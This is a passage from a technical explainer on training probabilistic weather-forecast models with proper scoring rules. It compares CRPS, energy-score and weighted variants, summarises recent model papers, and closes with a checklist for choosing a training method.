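All three options work well for one quantity at a time. With 50 bins per quantity, a histogram over two quantities needs 2,500 probabilities, and one over ten needs about 10^17, which is impractical.

### Weather models that only produce draws

*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a weather model that predicts 75 variables at each of about a million grid points, or 78 million numbers in total. A joint Gaussian over all of them would need a covariance matrix with about 6 × 10¹⁵ entries.

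Such models also forecast in short steps, typically six hours, and use each prediction as the input for the next. A network that outputs μ and σ at every point does not produce a weather map to use as that input. Feeding in the means would discard the uncertainty, and drawing each point independently would give neighbouring places unrelated weather. A noise-driven network avoids both problems because each draw is a complete map that can serve as the next input.

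*WeatherNext 3*, from Google, trains this way with the fair score, using two draws per case and 64 cases per step. Its finished forecasts have 64 members. Kossaifi's team also trains with two draws and the fair score. Several models described earlier use only two to four draws, at least in their later training stages. Training with so few draws is possible because the fair and almost fair scores have little or no bias.

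A fair score does not guarantee enough spread on new data. A large network makes smaller errors on its training data than on new weather, and it learns a spread that matches the training errors. *WeatherNext 3* compensates with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. During training, both draws for a case share the same switched-off parts, so dropout does not contribute to the spread being scored. In forecasting, each member has its own set of switched-off parts, which adds spread. A model trained with the formula can become overconfident for the same reason, since the formula gives an exact score only for the training data.

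The main alternatives to these models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a forecast through many small corrections. Kossaifi and colleagues compared the two approaches on nearly the same network. They also tested stochastic interpolants, which likewise build a forecast in many small steps. The times in the table are for one A100 processor, and the last column compares the forecasts with those of GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind.

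| Training method | Time for a 6-hour step | Time for one 15-day forecast | Skill against GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolant | 94 s | 94 min | Better for about a week, then similar |
| Diffusion | 88 s | 88 min | Similar, but worse for 500 hPa geopotential |
| CRPS, two draws | 3.3 s | 3.3 min | Worse for two days, better around days 8–10 |

The CRPS version is more than 25 times faster because it needs only one network evaluation per step. It was not the most accurate, and its spread remained too small. It also had extra layers for the noise and trained for twice as many cycles, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. For a forecaster who needs hundreds of ensemble members, the speed may matter more than a small loss of skill in the first two days.

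Training on samples can also take fairly little compute. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) reports a model that matches GenCast's average skill with 9.8% of the training compute. On the same processor, it produces a 15-day forecast in 36 seconds, compared with 37.5 minutes for GenCast. Much of the saving comes from the network's design. The first training stage uses a method related to diffusion, and the second uses the almost fair CRPS.

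### How CRPS training relates to diffusion

Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, show that CRPS training is a special case of a broader kind of diffusion training. Let X be the future weather and ε random noise. Diffusion training mixes the two,

X_t = (1 − t)X + tε,

where t runs from 0 (the clean future) to 1 (pure noise). An ordinary diffusion model sees today's weather and X_t, and learns the average of all the futures that could have produced them. It needs many steps because one average is not a realistic forecast.

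Park and his co-workers instead train the network to produce draws of the clean future, and score those draws with the fair CRPS. At t = 1 the mixture contains no information about the future, so the task is the same as ordinary CRPS training. At smaller t it contains some, which makes the task easier. The network uses the same parameters for these easier tasks as for the task at t = 1, and the trained model still needs only one evaluation per step.

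The extra tasks helped more when the network had to forecast further ahead in one step. For two network designs, they lowered the CRPS by 9.4% and 8.1% in direct three-day forecasts, but by only 0.8% and 0.1% in 12-hour forecasts. With ordinary CRPS training, the networks had begun to overfit on the three-day forecasts, and the extra tasks reduced this overfitting.

The large gains have limited practical value. For the first design, a model with ordinary CRPS training that advanced in 12-hour steps had a normalised CRPS of 0.142 after three days, compared with 0.169 for the improved model that jumped three days at once. Short steps therefore worked better, and the extra tasks made little difference when the model used them. On a finer grid, however, the extra tasks lowered the CRPS of one model in 94% of 840 combinations of variable and lead time, and of another in 82%. Park and colleagues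 have no theoretical guarantee of a benefit, but the change to an existing model is small enough to be worth trying.

### Forecasts of several quantities together

The average CRPS does not reward a model for learning how quantities vary together, and the effects are visible in *WeatherNext 3*. Its individual rain maps contain hexagonal patterns that follow the network's internal grid. In its station forecasts, a single member may be too warm worldwide, and its temperature can jump at the boundary between two six-hour steps. The medians and other quantiles are largely free of these faults outside Antarctica.

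The maps are still far more realistic than the loss alone would require. Rainfall forecasts did not systematically lose skill when averaged over increasingly large areas, although such averages depend on how neighbouring places vary together. One likely reason is that a single noise vector affects the whole globe at once, which favours coherent changes.

The energy score grades all the quantities jointly. It replaces the absolute differences in the second form of the CRPS with straight-line distances between vectors:

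ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

The energy score equals the CRPS when forecasting a single quantity. With several quantities, it is strictly proper for their joint distribution, provided the mean distance is finite. It has no simple closed form even for a joint Gaussian, so training on it requires samples.

The energy score is only weakly sensitive to correlation. For the two neighbouring towns, with σ = 2 °C in each and a correlation of 0.9, a forecast with the right μ and σ but no correlation has an expected energy score only 4% above the optimum. Doubling both σ values while keeping the correlation correct raises the expected score to 16% above the optimum.

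Scoring the difference between the towns' temperatures is far more sensitive to correlation. The difference has a true standard deviation of 0.89 °C, but the uncorrelated forecast implies 2.83 °C, which makes its expected CRPS for the difference 53% higher than the correct forecast's. If the joint forecast is Gaussian, so is the difference, and the ordinary formula applies. The usual scores are still needed, because a forecast that is five degrees too warm in both towns gets the difference right.

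Zheng and Sun's MVG-CRPS, the loss for joint Gaussians mentioned earlier, also avoids sampling. It rotates the forecast into directions in which the errors are uncorrelated, which are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. For the two towns, these are their shared warmth and their difference, each divided by √2 to preserve distances. The forecast's widths in these directions are 2.76 and 0.63 °C. The loss applies the Gaussian formula to each direction and adds the results:

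Σᵢ √λᵢ · g(wᵢ),

where λᵢ is the variance in direction i, wᵢ is the standardised error there and g is the Gaussian function derived earlier. Zheng and Sun prove that this loss is strictly proper for Gaussian forecasts. The example suggests why: the widths in the correct directions add up to 3.39 °C, compared with 4 °C for the towns taken separately, and no other pair of perpendicular directions gives a smaller sum.

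The construction is ambiguous if the forecast gives both towns the same σ and no correlation, because every pair of perpendicular directions is equally valid and the loss depends on which pair the software returns. In the example, the expected loss is then between 12% and 18% above the optimum. Changing the unit of only one quantity also changes the directions, which is awkward when a forecast combines temperatures with pressures. Finding the directions is also slow when there are many quantities, as is computing a joint likelihood.

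Conditional CRPS scores the quantities in sequence. It applies the ordinary CRPS to the first town's forecast, then updates the second town's forecast with the first town's observed temperature and scores that. For a joint Gaussian with equal widths, the updated forecast has

μ₂ + ρ(y₁ − μ₁) as its centre and σ√(1 − ρ²) as its width,

where ρ is the correlation. If both towns have μ = 20 °C and the first reaches 23 °C, the second town's forecast becomes 22.7 °C with a width of 0.87 °C. If the second then reaches 21 °C, its score is 1.22 °C. Because the true conditional distribution is best at every stage, the total is strictly proper for the joint distribution when the means are finite.

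This loss is highly sensitive to a missing correlation but less robust than the CRPS. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 40 °C in the first town while the second has an ordinary 20 °C. Updating the second forecast on this reading moves it to 38 °C and raises its score from 0.47 to 17.5 °C, so the faulty reading worsens the scores for both towns. The order of the quantities can also affect the result when the distribution family is wrong. A model that only produces samples cannot use this method because it has no formula for the conditional distributions.

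| Loss | Increase in expected loss when the forecast omits a correlation of 0.9 | Exact for a joint Gaussian? |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 0% | Yes |
| Energy score | 4% | No |
| MVG-CRPS | 12–18% | Yes |
| Conditional CRPS | 39% | Yes |
| CRPS of the difference | 53% | Yes |

The percentages measure only how strongly each loss penalises this one error. The amount of data needed to learn the correlation also depends on how noisy the slopes are.

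Weather models cannot use the closed forms at full size, so their developers add sampled terms to the average CRPS. *WeatherNext 3* also scores the global mean of rain and cloud, which corrected ensemble members that were too wet or too cloudy everywhere. This term made the hexagonal patterns in the station forecasts worse, so the developers omitted it from those forecasts. Kossaifi and colleagues break each map into waves of different lengths and apply the CRPS to the amplitude of each wave. This improves the amount of fine detail but does not check whether the detail is in the right place.

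Choi and Hong pass the draws and the actual weather through a frozen copy of their own network and add a loss term that compares the resulting internal features. Each feature combines several variables and neighbouring places, so the term scores their joint behaviour. In a smaller version of their model, adding the term lowered the ordinary CRPS by 3.0% for the same training time, so scoring joint behaviour can also improve the forecasts for each variable and place.

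In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) tested the choice of loss more directly by training the same one-degree weather model with the almost fair CRPS, an energy score over the whole globe, and an energy score over each point and its 16 nearest neighbours. The neighbourhood version also included a weak global term, because local scores alone can miss long-range dependence. Outside the tropics, the three models were about equally skilful. In the tropics, the neighbourhood score did best and the global energy score worst.

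The global score did not improve the fine detail in the maps either, which is expected because it responds only weakly to correlation. In further tests with smaller models, scoring each map's coarse and fine features separately worked much better. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. The models were small and trained briefly, so results may differ at higher resolutions.

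### Giving more weight to extremes

A forecaster who issues storm or heat warnings may want high thresholds to count more. They can multiply the squared gap by a weight w(x) before integrating, and the score remains proper for any non-negative weight. The simplest weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it.

This version equals the CRPS of the forecast censored at t, with any observation below t moved up to t, so it has an exact formula whenever the CRPS of the censored distribution does. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* derives such formulas for several families. For the Gaussian with μ = 20 °C and σ = 2 °C and a threshold of 22 °C, the weighted score is 0.80 °C if 23 °C occurs. It is 0.01 °C for any observation below 22 °C, whether 21 °C or 5 °C.

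Smoother weights seldom have a closed form. Hakvoort and colleagues wanted a weight that rises gradually with wind speed, so they trained on samples. The calculation is simple. Let v be a function whose slope is w. Then

weighted CRPS = E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½E|v(X) − v(X′)|,

and the program only has to apply v to every draw and to the observation before using the ordinary estimator. If F is known, summing the weighted squared gap over a fine grid is an alternative free of sampling noise.

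Emphasising extremes can make ordinary forecasts worse. In the earlier temperature example, errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C on 99% of days and 20 °C on the rest. Here we assume the large errors are real. With μ fixed at the correct 20 °C, a Gaussian trained on the ordinary CRPS has σ = 2.04 °C. If only thresholds above 30 °C count, the best σ is about 4 °C. This wider σ raises the expected ordinary CRPS on the 99% of ordinary days from 1.13 to 1.31 °C.

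The wider Gaussian matches even the tail at only one point. It predicts an error above 10 °C about every 80 days, but the true interval is 160 days. It predicts an error above 20 °C less than once in 4,000 years, but one occurs about every 315 days. A mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian could match both the center and the tail, which would remove the conflict between them.

Wessel and colleagues found this trade-off in forecasts of UK wind speeds. Hakvoort and colleagues found a strong trade-off for their linear models, even after tuning the weight. With their best neural networks, a tuned weight improved the forecasts of extremes without a significant loss at ordinary wind speeds. This is consistent with the idea that the trade-off is weaker for flexible models. A cautious way to train is to add the weighted score to the ordinary one, so that poor forecasts on ordinary days are still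 penalized.

### Choosing a method

Five questions settle most cases, and a forecaster can take them in this order:

1. Does the model have a formula for its distribution? If it can only produce draws, train on the fair or almost fair score.
2. Does the family fit? Check how often observations fall in each part of the forecast distribution. If the fit is poor, try a heavier-tailed family, a mixture, a histogram or quantiles before turning to samples.
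3. How much computation does one draw take? If draws are nearly free, a hundred or more make the sampled loss almost as good as the formula. If each draw needs its own network pass, use two to four and spend the rest of the budget on more cases.
4. Will anyone use the joint distribution, for example through totals, differences or maps? If so, the average CRPS needs an extra term or a joint score.
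5. Do some outcomes matter more than others? A single threshold may keep the formula. For other weights, use a grid if F is known and samples if it is not.

A network that forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature at one weather station can output μ and σ, and it has no joint distribution to model. The closed-form CRPS is the natural starting point for training it, with likelihood as a check on the distribution family. If fronts regularly produce two peaks, a mixture of two or three Gaussians can represent them without sampling. *WeatherNext 3* forecasts station temperatures with samples because it gets them from a global model that already works that way, a reason that doesn't apply to a forecaster with a single station.

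Suppose an electricity supplier forecasts demand in ten regions, and the regional figures must add up to the national total. This rule is linear, so the supplier can project a joint Gaussian and score the result exactly. As described earlier, this made training several times faster than projecting 100 samples per step. Scoring the national total also provides some training signal for the correlations between regions, because the uncertainty of the total depends on them. If power cuts are the main concern, the supplier can add a threshold score for the total and still use a formula instead of samples. Samples become useful if the rules are strongly non-linear or if regional demand is too skewed for a Gaussian.

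A global weather model is better trained on samples, because no formula can describe the 78 million related numbers it predicts. Training works best with two to four draws per case, a fair or almost fair score, and a term that scores coarse and fine features separately. Developers should check the spread on new data with a much larger ensemble than they used in training, and look at individual maps as well as the average CRPS.
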